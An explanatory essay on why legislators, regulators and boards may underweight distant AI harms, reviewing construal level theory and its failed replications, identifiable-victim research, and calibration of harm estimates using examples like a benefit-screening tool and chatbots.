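# Why decision makers far from a harm underweight it, and what this means for AI oversight

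## What a distant decision maker has to judge, and what judging it well means

Psychological distance is how far away an event seems to the person thinking about it. An event can seem distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to strangers, or is unlikely. The idea comes from social psychology, and people who write about technology policy often use it to explain weak oversight. They argue that legislators, regulators and company directors rarely see the harms that AI systems do, and that people give less weight to a distant harm than to a close one.

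An official who has to rank such harms might be comparing three systems already in use: a tool that screens benefit claims, a chatbot that teenagers talk to at night, and a voice generator that fraudsters use to ring pensioners. The official has staff time for one thorough investigation this year, possibly two. The official has never met anyone harmed by these systems and probably won't before the decision is due, so has to rely on what other people have selected and written down. Whoever prepares that material can try to make the harm feel closer or to make the official's understanding of it more accurate. Evidence that makes the harm feel closer may not improve the official's understanding, and sometimes makes it worse.

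### Who makes these judgments, and what reaches them

An oversight body is any legislature, regulator, public agency or company board with power over how an AI system is used. US state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 were signed into law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. A year later the agency was investigating Anthropic and other developers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Company boards get less attention, but they can withdraw a product faster than a legislature can pass a law.

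Complaints are the most direct channel to such a body, but a limited one. For *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, Gizmodo asked the commission for a year of consumer complaints about ChatGPT and learned that it had received 93. Some were about mental health, and others were about a subscription that was hard to cancel or feeding advice that made a puppy sick.

Company figures for the same product are very different. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, those rates come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

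The official needs to know how many people the chatbot made worse, and neither source shows this. Complaints come only from people who knew where to complain and bothered to. The company's rates include everyone who seemed to be in distress while using the chatbot, many of whom would have been in distress without it. OpenAI also warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported figures a great deal, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will flag some people wrongly.

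A regulator with legal powers can ask for more. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, used in the 2025 inquiry, requires companies to report monthly counts of active users by age group, the length of chat sessions, and their own assessments of negative impacts. The user count is the denominator, the number of people or uses among which the harms occurred, and is needed to turn 93 complaints, or any other tally, into a rate.

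News is another channel, and it also feeds the public databases of AI incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, up from 233 the year before. The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically in many languages, reached 435 in January 2026 alone. The totals differ so much because the two projects collect incidents differently. Stanford HAI cautions that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and highly visible incidents. A rise in its count could reflect more harm, more coverage, or both.

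There are also hearings, where people speak for themselves, and letters from one body to another. In February, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the chairman and ranking member of the US Senate's committee on aging, wrote to the commission with concerns about what chatbots do to older adults and people with disabilities. They welcomed its inquiry, which had centered on children, and in effect asked it to look at these other groups too.

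### Four distances and three kinds of evidence

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman gave the standard account of distance in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They measure an event's distance from the self, here and now, along four dimensions: when it occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. *Climate Change From a Distance*, which applies the theory to global warming, repeats this list.

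Temporal distance is the gap in time, as when a board weighs what a tutoring app will do to pupils' reading in ten years. Spatial distance is physical distance, as when a regulator in Dublin reads about a content-moderation system failing in Myanmar. Social distance is how unlike or unfamiliar the affected people are, as when a salaried official considers a claimant whose rent depends on a screening tool. Likelihood distance, which some papers call hypothetical distance, is how improbable or unreal the event seems, as when a medical chatbot could recommend a fatal dose but nobody has yet recorded a case.

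The theory also proposes that people think about distant things more abstractly, or at a higher "construal level". Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, people think of it as a celebration of the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. There are problems with the evidence on whether distance reliably has this effect and whether it then makes people give a harm less weight.

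Distance is defined relative to the observer, so a wrongly refused benefit claim is close to the caseworker and far from the minister, but the claimant's loss is the same. Time, place and social closeness therefore should not affect an estimate of how large a harm is. A regulator may have good legal reasons to put its own country's residents first, but those reasons come from its mandate. Likelihood is different. A harm with half the probability deserves half the weight, other things equal, so an official who cares less about improbable harms may be reasoning well.

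The material that reaches such an official is mostly testimony, scenarios and statistics. Testimony is a first-hand account by someone who suffered a harm or saw it happen, as when a woman tells a committee how a screening tool stopped her payments and what she sold to cover the rent. A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step account of a harm that could happen, such as a staff memo tracing how a planned update to the tool might misread a change of address, cut off a disabled claimant in December and leave the appeal unopened until March. Statistics are counts, rates and comparisons, such as the share of all claimants whom the tool wrongly refused last year. Statistical framing is how a document presents those numbers, for example as a percentage or a head count, alone or beside another figure.

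### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between judgment and fact. For an official ranking harms it has a factual part and a part about priorities.

Factual calibration is how close an estimate is to the true number. If the official believes that the tool wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year and the real figure is 8,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight, however strongly the official feels about it. Proportionate weight means giving a larger harm more time, money and urgency than a smaller one.

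Both parts need a measure of size, and the usual one is a product of three terms:

expected harm = people exposed × probability of harm per person × severity

In an invented case, two million people a year claim a benefit, and a screening tool wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, or 8,000 people. If each goes ten weeks without money before an appeal corrects the error, the expected harm is 80,000 weeks without income, or a little over 1,500 person-years. A rival tool with an error rate of 0.04% would be ten times safer for any single claimant, but if it screened 20 million claimants, it would also wrongly refuse 8,000 people.

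Severity is the hardest term to measure. Weeks without income is an adequate measure for comparing two benefits tools, but ranking wrongful refusals against suicides requires a common scale, and choosing that scale is a moral judgment. An average also hides large differences among the 8,000 people, some of whom have savings while others lose their homes.

European law already applies a version of proportionate weight. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Risk levels*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, states the practical consequence: "the higher the risk posed by an AI application, the stricter the regulation." The Act's definition doesn't list the number of people exposed as a separate term. The formula does, because AI systems in wide use differ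 most in how many people they expose.

Economists measure how proportionate judgments are using elasticity, the percentage change in a judgment for each one percent change in the size of the harm or benefit. For larger changes, if a harm grows by some factor, its weight grows by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a harm ten times larger gets ten times the weight. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) measured an elasticity of 0.33 among US federal officials valuing public programs. At that elasticity, a harm ten times larger gets about 2.1 times the weight (10^0.33), and one a hundred times larger gets about 4.6 times. When elasticity is near zero, the number of victims hardly affects the judgment, which psychologists call scope insensitivity.

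Toma and Bell offer a simple model of how a low elasticity can arise. Their subject is the good that programs do, but the arithmetic carries over to harms. The official reads the true impact, m, as

m̂ = λm + (1 − λ)p

where p is what the official expected before seeing the evidence and λ, between 0 and 1, is sensitivity to it. When the evidence is hard to interpret, λ falls and the judgment stays near the prior expectation. Suppose an official expects a typical AI harm to affect 1,000 people and gives the evidence and that expectation equal weight on a logarithmic scale. A harm to 100,000 people then registers as 10,000. A harm to 10 people registers as 100. The same habit of mind shrinks the large harm and inflates the small one.

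An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. In the same model, officials can also care about things other than impact, such as a program's visibility or the kind of people it serves, and Toma and Bell accept that such preferences may explain part of what they measured. Their preregistration, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers* (Bell and Toma, 2021), described officials as possibly "under-sensitive" relative to a utilitarian benchmark, which adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally. Many people reject that benchmark for public decisions. Someone could hold that a state agency's first wrongful refusal is an injustice that demands a response, whether ten or ten thousand more follow. The benchmark is still useful because an official who departs from it should be able to justify doing so, and confusion about a table doesn't justify it.

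Elasticity also doesn't measure factual calibration. An official who triples every figure they hear has an elasticity of exactly 1 but is wrong every time.

### Concern and accuracy

Suppose a witness's testimony leads two officials to raise their estimates of the tool's yearly wrongful refusals by 5,000 each. The true number is 8,000, so the official who started at 3,000 is now right, while the one who started at 8,000 now believes 13,000. A researcher who measured only the increase would conclude that the testimony was equally effective on both. Officials also have to rank harms, and that ranking would not change if the testimony raised an official's worry about every AI system by the same amount.

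There is a psychological reason to expect that being more concerned about a harm won't always mean judging it more accurately. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue that the emotions people feel when making a decision help drive their response to a risk, and that these emotions react to things like vividness and immediacy, which don't enter into a reasoned estimate of the danger. They point out that many people strongly fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but have little fear of car accidents, which are likelier. Making a harm more vivid might correct an official who had been neglecting it, but it might equally make them too afraid of an unlikely AI harm.

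Most research cited on this subject can't distinguish these outcomes because it measures concern, donations or support for a policy. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) is a careful recent example. It showed policymakers descriptions of two programs, varied the evidence behind each (a focus group, a correlation, a before-and-after comparison, a randomized trial), and asked which, if any, they would recommend for testing or implementation. The answers show what persuades policymakers, but not whether they picked the program that works better. Calderon and colleagues' experiments on distance measured how abstractly people think about actions, which is an even less direct measure of the weight they give a harm. Toma and Bell come closer because they compared each valuation with the amount of impact, but they used hypothetical programs and gave participants the numbers, so nobody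 had to estimate anything.

Concern still matters, because an official who knows the figure is 8,000 and feels nothing may not act. But more concern helps only where a harm has been getting less attention than its size warrants, and finding that out requires an estimate of its size.

A decision maker can therefore give too little weight to a distant harm or too much to a vivid one, and the same body can make both errors. People worried about AI mostly warn that harms will be neglected. Ambrose (2026) warns of overreaction in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose argues that lawmakers reflexively try to protect children from every new technology, and that the rush of state chatbot bills includes remedies, such as age verification and blanket bans, that did not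 work for social media. Ambrose wants lawmakers to avoid moral panic and aim narrower safeguards at documented harms.

That may be right about the remedies. A count of bills alone doesn't show overreaction, though, because it measures attention rather than how many children chatbots harm or how badly. The advice to stick to documented harms is also weak when the documentation amounts to 93 complaints in a year, since it would overlook harms to people who don't complain. But the senators who wrote on behalf of older and disabled people are in the same position as Ambrose. Their letter could be correcting a neglect or adding one more worry to a crowded list, depending on how many people are harmed and how badly.

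## Checking whether distance itself weakens the judgment

Construal level theory, Trope and Liberman's account of how people think about things outside their immediate experience, is the psychological basis for the claim that officials neglect AI harms because the harms are far away. The theory is narrower than people usually assume, and recent large studies have failed to find most of the effect it predicts.

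### From distance to abstraction, and from abstraction to weight

According to the theory, people can't directly experience next year, another city or a stranger's day, so they have to picture these things from what they already know. Details are a poor guide at a distance because they tend to change. *Climate Change From a Distance* gives the example of someone who plans to "exercise regularly" in the long term and to "go for a run before work" in the short term. The run depends on the weather and the working day, but the general aim holds in most circumstances.

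That is why the theory links distance with abstraction, which means thinking more about why someone does a thing than how, and more about its general features than its details. A minister thinking abstractly about a benefit-screening tool thinks of quicker decisions or less fraud, while a caseworker thinks of the refusal letter, the phone queue and the appeal form. According to the theory, this difference affects what people predict, how they evaluate things and what they intend to do.

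To conclude that people give distant harms less weight, we must also assume that thinking about a harm abstractly makes them give it less weight. This may be true of some harms, but the opposite is just as easy to imagine. Abstract thinking brings principles to mind, so a wrongful refusal may look worse as a breach of someone's rights than as a mix-up over a change of address.

In 2008, Eyal, Liberman and Trope found that people judged moral wrongs more harshly when the wrongs were distant. Gong and Medin later found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reported four larger studies and found no systematic effect of distance in time, though its result for social distance agreed with the 2008 paper. Anyone who cites construal level theory to show that officials care less about remote victims has to explain why Liberman and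 Trope, who developed the theory, found harsher judgments of remote wrongs.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Calderon and colleagues tested the link between distance and abstraction on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, and published the final version in 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories took part, and expert reviewers commented on the plan before data collection began. The participants' average age was just under 22.

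All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form, the most common questionnaire for measuring abstraction. Each item names an action and offers two descriptions of it, one about how a person does it and one about why. For locking a door, the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of "why" descriptions a person picks. Half the participants in each experiment imagined the actions in a near setting, and the other half imagined them in a distant one.

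The experiments on time and space repeated two well-known studies from 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable studies of social distance or likelihood to repeat, so it adapted the same design for those. The effects below are given as d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. A positive d means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

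| Distance | Near setting | Distant setting | Original d | New d | New d, allowing for how positive the wording is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Space | A new home near one's own city | A new home near a far-off city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Social | A person much like oneself | A person with little in common | none | −0.27 | 0.006 |
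| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of needing help to move | A 5% chance | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |

For time, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 "why" descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The standard deviation was about four points, so this difference of 0.32 gives the d of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.003 to 0.16, so even its upper end is less than a fifth of the original effect. For space and likelihood, the intervals included zero.

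The effect of social distance was the opposite of what was expected because of how the questionnaire was worded. A reviewer had suggested early on that the "why" descriptions might sound nicer, and other people rated them as more positive when the team asked. For example, "making the room look fresh" is a more flattering description of painting a room than "applying brush strokes". People chose the more flattering description more often for someone like themselves, which made them seem to think more abstractly about a socially close person. The effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for how positive each description was.

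The 1998 study had 32 participants, the 2006 study had 68, and the median experiment in this literature had 70. An experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the new estimate for time. Small studies that happen to find a large effect are easier to publish than those that find nothing, so the published results can make an effect look much larger than it is. Calderon and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Maier and colleagues that corrected the older experiments for this bias and estimated that the average effect of distance on abstraction was near zero.

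*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports a similar result from a separate project that repeated 20 randomly selected published studies. The new samples were 2.5 times the original size, with 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the studies failed to replicate, and the average correlation was below 0.10, significantly smaller than in the originals. The random selection addresses the concern that skeptics chose the weakest studies to repeat. The audit's abstract doesn't break the results down by type of distance, so we can't tell from it whether any type held up better than the rest.

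### The defenders' reply

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, published in the same journal as the multilab test, defenders of the theory blame the failure on how Calderon and colleagues ran the experiments. They say that many participants weren't paying attention, some weren't answering in their native language, and translations changed the meaning of the materials. They also call the distance manipulations confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the wording was. Their reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication both show an effect of distance in time.

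Some of these objections can be tested with the data. About 17% of participants failed a question about which setting they had been asked to imagine, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08 and hardly changed the others. If poor translations had hidden a strong effect, results should have differed by language, and the team found no sign that they did. The questionnaire was also sensitive enough to detect a large effect, since scores shifted by a d of 1.42 when researchers directly told people to think abstractly or concretely.

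The complaint about weak manipulations is harder to dismiss. Calderon and colleagues checked that "next year" feels further away than "tomorrow", but they asked people who had just done a different experiment, and people can agree that next year is far off without spending time imagining it. In an earlier study, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had students pick out the date one day or one year ahead, then spend a full minute imagining their life at that point. The effect was 0.28 among the 485 students they kept in the analysis.

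That is more than three times the multilab estimate and less than a third of the original. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished study by Bar-Anan, the largest in their table with 897 people, in which distance in time made people think slightly less abstractly (−0.18). Imagining a distant time probably does make people think a little more abstractly, at least when they put some effort into it. But the defenders' new evidence covers only distance in time. An official in a capital city is separated from the people harmed by a screening tool mostly by place and way of life. For those distances, the reply gives reasons to doubt the failed tests but offers no successful test.

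### Whether closeness changes concern

Even if the critics are right that distance has no effect on abstraction, officials might still neglect distant harms, because none of these experiments measured concern. Distance could lower a harm's weight in other ways, for instance because people feel less for strangers or think that a foreign problem is somebody else's job. The failed replications remove one proposed explanation for neglect and the confidence that people drew from it.

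Research on climate change bears more directly on the question, because campaigners have often tried to make the problem feel nearer. *Climate Change From a Distance* reports two Australian surveys, each with a little over 200 people, and an experiment with 319. In the first survey, people who felt closer to climate change were more willing to make personal sacrifices for the environment, but this link did not appear in the second. In the experiment, researchers tried to change both distance and abstraction, and neither attempt raised donations. Abstraction had no relationship with distance in any of the three studies.

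A correlation like the one in the first survey is weak evidence that making climate change feel closer would make people care more, because people who already care may follow news about it and so come to see it as close. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, notes that much of the support for bringing climate change closer is correlational and that there is little evidence that this works on its own.

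The best evidence that distance itself weakens judgment comes from a tournament, in which researchers test many interventions on the same outcomes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3%, while writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. No intervention got people to do more of an effortful task that led to real tree planting, and several made them do less. The interventions worked mainly on people who weren't already skeptical about climate change.

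*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* takes these results as support for reducing distance, and counts the letter as a way of reducing social distance. We can reasonably conclude from the tournament that there is some effect. But a gain of two or three percent is small compared with the errors an oversight body needs to correct, such as an estimate that is wrong by a factor of eight. The gains also went mostly to people who needed them least. People writing a letter to the future also think about responsibility and legacy, so we can't attribute the letter's success to closeness alone.

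Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) later tested a more personal version in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They gave US parents one of three texts about the climate in 2050: a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger living then, or an AI-written letter from their own child as an adult. Each text described one future with strong climate policy and one without it. The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who opened both descriptions.

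Both letters raised parents' empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letter and 0.54 for the child's. Support for climate policy barely changed, by −0.01 and −0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Donations of a 50-cent bonus rose by three and four percentage points, but both confidence intervals included zero. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's, even though few people are socially closer to a parent than their own child.

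This experiment is limited in two ways. The letters didn't clearly reduce the psychological distance the researchers measured, so it tests the effect of emotional letters better than the effect of closeness itself. The researchers also dropped parents who hadn't read both futures, which left 659 people with the report but only 480 with the child's letter. This could have made the groups differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent.

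One of its exploratory results is more relevant to accuracy. Parents who read a letter thought the good future less likely than parents who read the report, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. All three texts were based on the same forecasts. The letter format was meant to make people care, but it changed their judgment of a factual question, and nothing in the experiment suggests that this made the judgment more accurate.

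Closeness may also change which existing attitudes people rely on when they judge a risk. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) uses construal level theory to argue that reducing distance shouldn't directly make people more willing to act. In its two experiments, people with a distant focus relied more on their skepticism when judging the risk, while people with a close focus relied more on their fear. The fear result is tentative because it appeared only for the fear people reported, not when the researchers tried to induce fear. If it holds, bringing a chatbot harm closer to a board would most affect directors who already feared chatbots, whether or not their fear was justified.

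### When the distant harm looks larger

Distance does not always make a harm seem smaller, since people sometimes expect others to be affected more than themselves. In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) analyzed a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022 that asked employed US adults about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally, while 40% expected one on themselves. Similarly, *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports that people are more likely to believe climate change will harm others than themselves.

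Ford points out that calling the gap wishful thinking would require knowing how exposed each worker really is, which nobody does. The two answers can also both be correct. If AI will have a major impact on 40 of every 100 workers, all 100 can correctly predict a major impact on workers generally, but only 40 should expect one themselves.

Ford therefore looks at how the gap changes with experience of AI. Among workers who expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, 49% of lighter users and 59% of heavy users in his model also expected a major impact on themselves. Among those who didn't expect a general impact, about 9% of each group expected a personal one. He concludes that using AI makes its risk to oneself more concrete.

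That may be so, but heavy users could also have jobs that AI will change more, and Ford accepts that his data can't fully separate the two explanations. The survey is also old. It took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of the workers counted as heavy users, so most of their AI use can't have been of the chatbots people now think of. The question also asked about "impact", which could include a pay rise.

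Even so, the answers show that people can rate an effect on others as larger than the effect on themselves, so social distance does not automatically shrink an estimate. The survey does not show how much those workers would give up to protect the others, and they could still neglect a harm they had estimated accurately. For example, an official could correctly report the number of wrongful refusals and still put off dealing with them.

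### Which distance to look for

Someone preparing evidence for an oversight body should first separate likelihood, the only kind of distance that properly lowers a harm's weight, from the other three. If an official calls a fatal chatbot error remote, it is useful to ask what probability they have in mind and compare it with the evidence. Making the error feel imminent would only hide a disagreement about its probability. A long delay needs similar care. Ten years may leave time to fix a tutoring app before it damages many pupils' reading, or the damage may be hard to undo by the time anyone measures it.

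A check on geographic or social distance should look for a fact that the distance has kept from the official. A director who has never lived on benefits may think of ten weeks without payment as an inconvenience, when for some claimants it means losing their home. Information about rent arrears and evictions can correct this error about severity. A photograph of the claimant's street might make the director feel closer to the claimant without correcting it. Some harms are missing from the official's files altogether, and closeness to the cases on file won't make up for that.

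To help identify which problem is present, the official can compare a tool used at home with an identical one used abroad on the same number of similar people. For each, the official estimates how many people the tool harms, how likely each person is to suffer the harm and how badly. If the estimates differ, the official probably has a mistaken belief about one of the places. If the estimates match but the priority differs, the cause may be the body's legal mandate or a preference for its own residents, and the official should have to defend that openly.

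Trying to make a harm feel closer skips this diagnosis and applies the same remedy whether the official has misjudged how many people are harmed, has misjudged how severe the harm is, or has understood both and decided that another harm matters more. It also acts on one harm at a time. If a campaign brings the teenagers' chatbot vividly to mind in the week when the official must choose what to investigate, the screening tool and the voice scams are still harming as many people as the week before.

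## Checking whether feeling distorts the judgment

Large replications have mostly failed to find that people give more to a named victim. Campaigners who want a remote harm to feel closer usually tell the story of one person it hurt. They assume that people feel more for a specific person than for a number, and that this feeling decides how much people do about the harm. If they are right, an official could rank a small harm with a known victim above a much larger harm without one. There is somewhat better evidence for a different problem, that feelings change little when a harm becomes much more likely or hurts many more people.

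### One named child, millions of unnamed people

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that people would send money for a little girl who needed an operation, but few would care if worse hospitals slightly increased preventable deaths. Psychologists now call this the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to help one specified person more than unnamed people described by a number.

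The effect is hard to test because a story about a particular victim usually includes other details, such as that the victim is young or did nothing wrong, and readers may respond to those instead. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by telling people nothing about the victim. In their game, some participants lost the money they had received, and those who kept theirs could share it with a victim known only by a number. People gave more when the researchers had already drawn the number than when they were about to draw it. People also gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, when its appeal was for a family already chosen rather than one still to be chosen, although they were told nothing about the family in either case.

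Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, to see what happens when people learn that they are inconsistent. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children inviting them to donate any of the money. Half the letters gave figures on hunger in Africa, such as three million children short of food in Malawi. The other half had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and a few lines about her. Before reading the letter, half the participants in each group read a short lesson saying that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics.

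| | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson first | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but only by cutting what they gave to Rokia. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read about Rokia alone, $1.14 when they read the statistics alone and $1.43 when they read both. In a third, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just answered questions about their feelings. Neither exercise changed what people gave after reading the statistics.

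Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thinking weakens people's sympathy for a single victim without making them sympathize more with large numbers of victims. If this applied to a company board, adding figures to a claimant's story would make directors care less about that claimant and no more about the other 7,999 people the screening tool had wrongly refused.

Their data on feelings fit this explanation less well. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia didn't report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings and donations were more closely correlated among people who read about her without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). Small and colleagues also point out that there is no correct amount to donate, so their experiments can show that people treat victims inconsistently, but not whether people gave too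 much to Rokia or too little to everyone else.

### The replications

The two letters differed in more than whether the victim had a name. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that the letter about Rokia had a photograph, told a story, explained how the money would help and was about a child. The statistical letter was a list of bullet points without a photograph. It didn't explain what a donation would do, and it covered adults as well as children.

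Hart and colleagues removed these differences in two experiments with about 2,000 Americans in total. The first used an appeal for poor single mothers that described one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions. Participants rated their feelings, said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, and gave their views on related bills in Congress. In both experiments, the researchers found no significant difference between describing one person and describing many.

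Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the 2006 finding in 2024. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. Identification explained essentially none of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 0.3%.

Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier meta-analysis of 41 results, which had found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. That accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation. The three largest and most reliable studies had found almost no correlation, including one with 12,802 participants that found 0.004. When Maier and colleagues adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

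These results give little reason to expect that showing people a victim's name and face will, by itself, make them do much more about a harm. They don't rule out an effect in particular circumstances. The meta-analysis found the effect mainly in appeals for a single photographed child living in poverty, a common kind of charity appeal but not much like a regulator's case file.

A recent experiment did find a difference, though not quite the expected one. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, showed 460 people a video of about five and a half minutes on the food crisis in Somalia, then let them donate any part of a $2 bonus. People gave an average of $1.02 after a video about individual Somalis, $0.86 after one made of charts and figures, and $0.75 after one that mixed the two. Only the gap between the individual stories and the mixture was statistically significant.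 This agrees with the earlier finding that adding statistics to a story lowers donations, but Hart and colleagues tested a similar combination and found no drop. Lee-Robbins and Adar also had fewer participants than planned, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it as a reason to remove statistics from briefings.

### Being named, being alone and being one of many

Much of the confusion in this research comes from treating separate comparisons as one. With the screening tool, an official might care more about a refused claimant whose name and photograph are in the file than about one described only as "a claimant", which would be an effect of identification. The official might also care more about one named claimant than about eight named claimants, which would be an effect of the victim being alone. Scope insensitivity, where the number of victims hardly affects how much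 the official cares, can occur whether or not the victims are named.

The letter about Rokia changed all of these at once, because it compared one named girl with millions of unnamed people. In 2005, Kogut and Ritov varied identification and number separately. They asked Israeli students to help either one sick child or eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. These details increased giving only when there was one child.

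Other researchers repeated that experiment in 2019 with 2,003 Americans and analyzed 1,835 responses. Participants read that a drug could save the child or children if the medical center raised $500,000, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. The average gift was about $3 in every version, and neither names nor the number of children made a significant difference, alone or in combination. Many participants chose the full $5, so the upper limit could have hidden some differences, and people may give imaginary money more freely than their own.

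In the failed replication, participants didn't favor one child over eight, but they didn't give more to save eight either, even though the same $500,000 would save eight times as many lives. They also reported about as much distress over one child as over eight, so the result doesn't suggest that their feelings were calibrated to the number of lives at stake. An official who responded to AI harms this way would get the priorities wrong even without seeing a photograph.

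Social distance, in the form of group membership, did have a modest effect on concern. People offered less to children with Russian names than to children described as American (d = −0.24). They also felt less distress about the children with Russian names.

Small and colleagues suggested that proportions might explain part of the identifiable victim effect. A child trapped in a well is the only child in that well, so rescuing her solves the whole problem, whereas helping one of three million hungry children seems to barely reduce it. Other experiments found that people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate two of those studies in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and the effects for the first went in the opposite direction. Proportions may still affect judgments, but it isn't safe to assume that a larger denominator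 always makes people care less.

### When stronger feelings don't change the decision

Stronger feelings don't always increase giving. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies in which a total of 7,996 people made hypothetical donations or rated their feelings. Most of the studies used an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 kindergarten children from poor families. Some versions added a photograph of a girl, or a photograph and a description of Laura, aged four, whose parents can barely pay for rent and food. Identifying a child strengthened people's feelings but didn't raise the amount they would give.

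Moche and colleagues compared two appeals for childhood cancer treatment, a description of a hospital's work and a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer. The letter produced stronger feelings but lower donations. Someone who measured only how moved readers were would have chosen the letter, which raised less money, and would not have learned whether readers understood the need.

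Feelings did matter, though, because people who rated their emotions before choosing an amount gave more than people who rated them afterward. Moche and colleagues also mention their earlier study, in which deliberate thinking reduced giving to a single identified victim without increasing giving to many. That result supports the 2006 experiments' finding about deliberation, even though the difference between one victim and many that those experiments relied on has largely failed to replicate.

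Donations are also a poor stand-in for the decisions an oversight body makes. Hart and colleagues describe research by Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare policies more after reading statistics about poverty than after reading about one poor person. In a study by Hart, a story about many polar bears at risk produced more support for climate policy than a story about one. One possible reason is that an individual case leads people to ask what the individual did wrong. A committee that hears about a claimant who missed a letter may start discussing the claimant's paperwork instead of the tool's error rate.

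### How feelings affect judgments of risk

Officials spend more time judging risks than making donations, so the risk-as-feelings hypothesis is more relevant to their work. Loewenstein and colleagues proposed it as an alternative to the standard theory of choice, in which people estimate how bad and how likely each possible outcome is, combine the two and act on the result. In this theory, people may take into account an emotion they expect to have later, such as regret, but what they feel while deciding doesn't affect their choice.

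Loewenstein and colleagues argue that present feelings such as dread and worry influence decisions in several ways. A sober assessment that a chatbot is dangerous can cause fear, which then drives the decision. Fear can also come before any assessment, as when a sudden noise frightens someone who doesn't yet know its source. And feelings can change the assessment itself. In an experiment by Johnson and Tversky that they cite, people who had read sad newspaper articles estimated higher risks from various causes of death, such as floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones.

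This last influence is the most worrying for factual calibration. An official who reads about a teenager's suicide in the morning might overestimate the error rate of a benefits tool in the afternoon, even though the suicide is no evidence about the tool.

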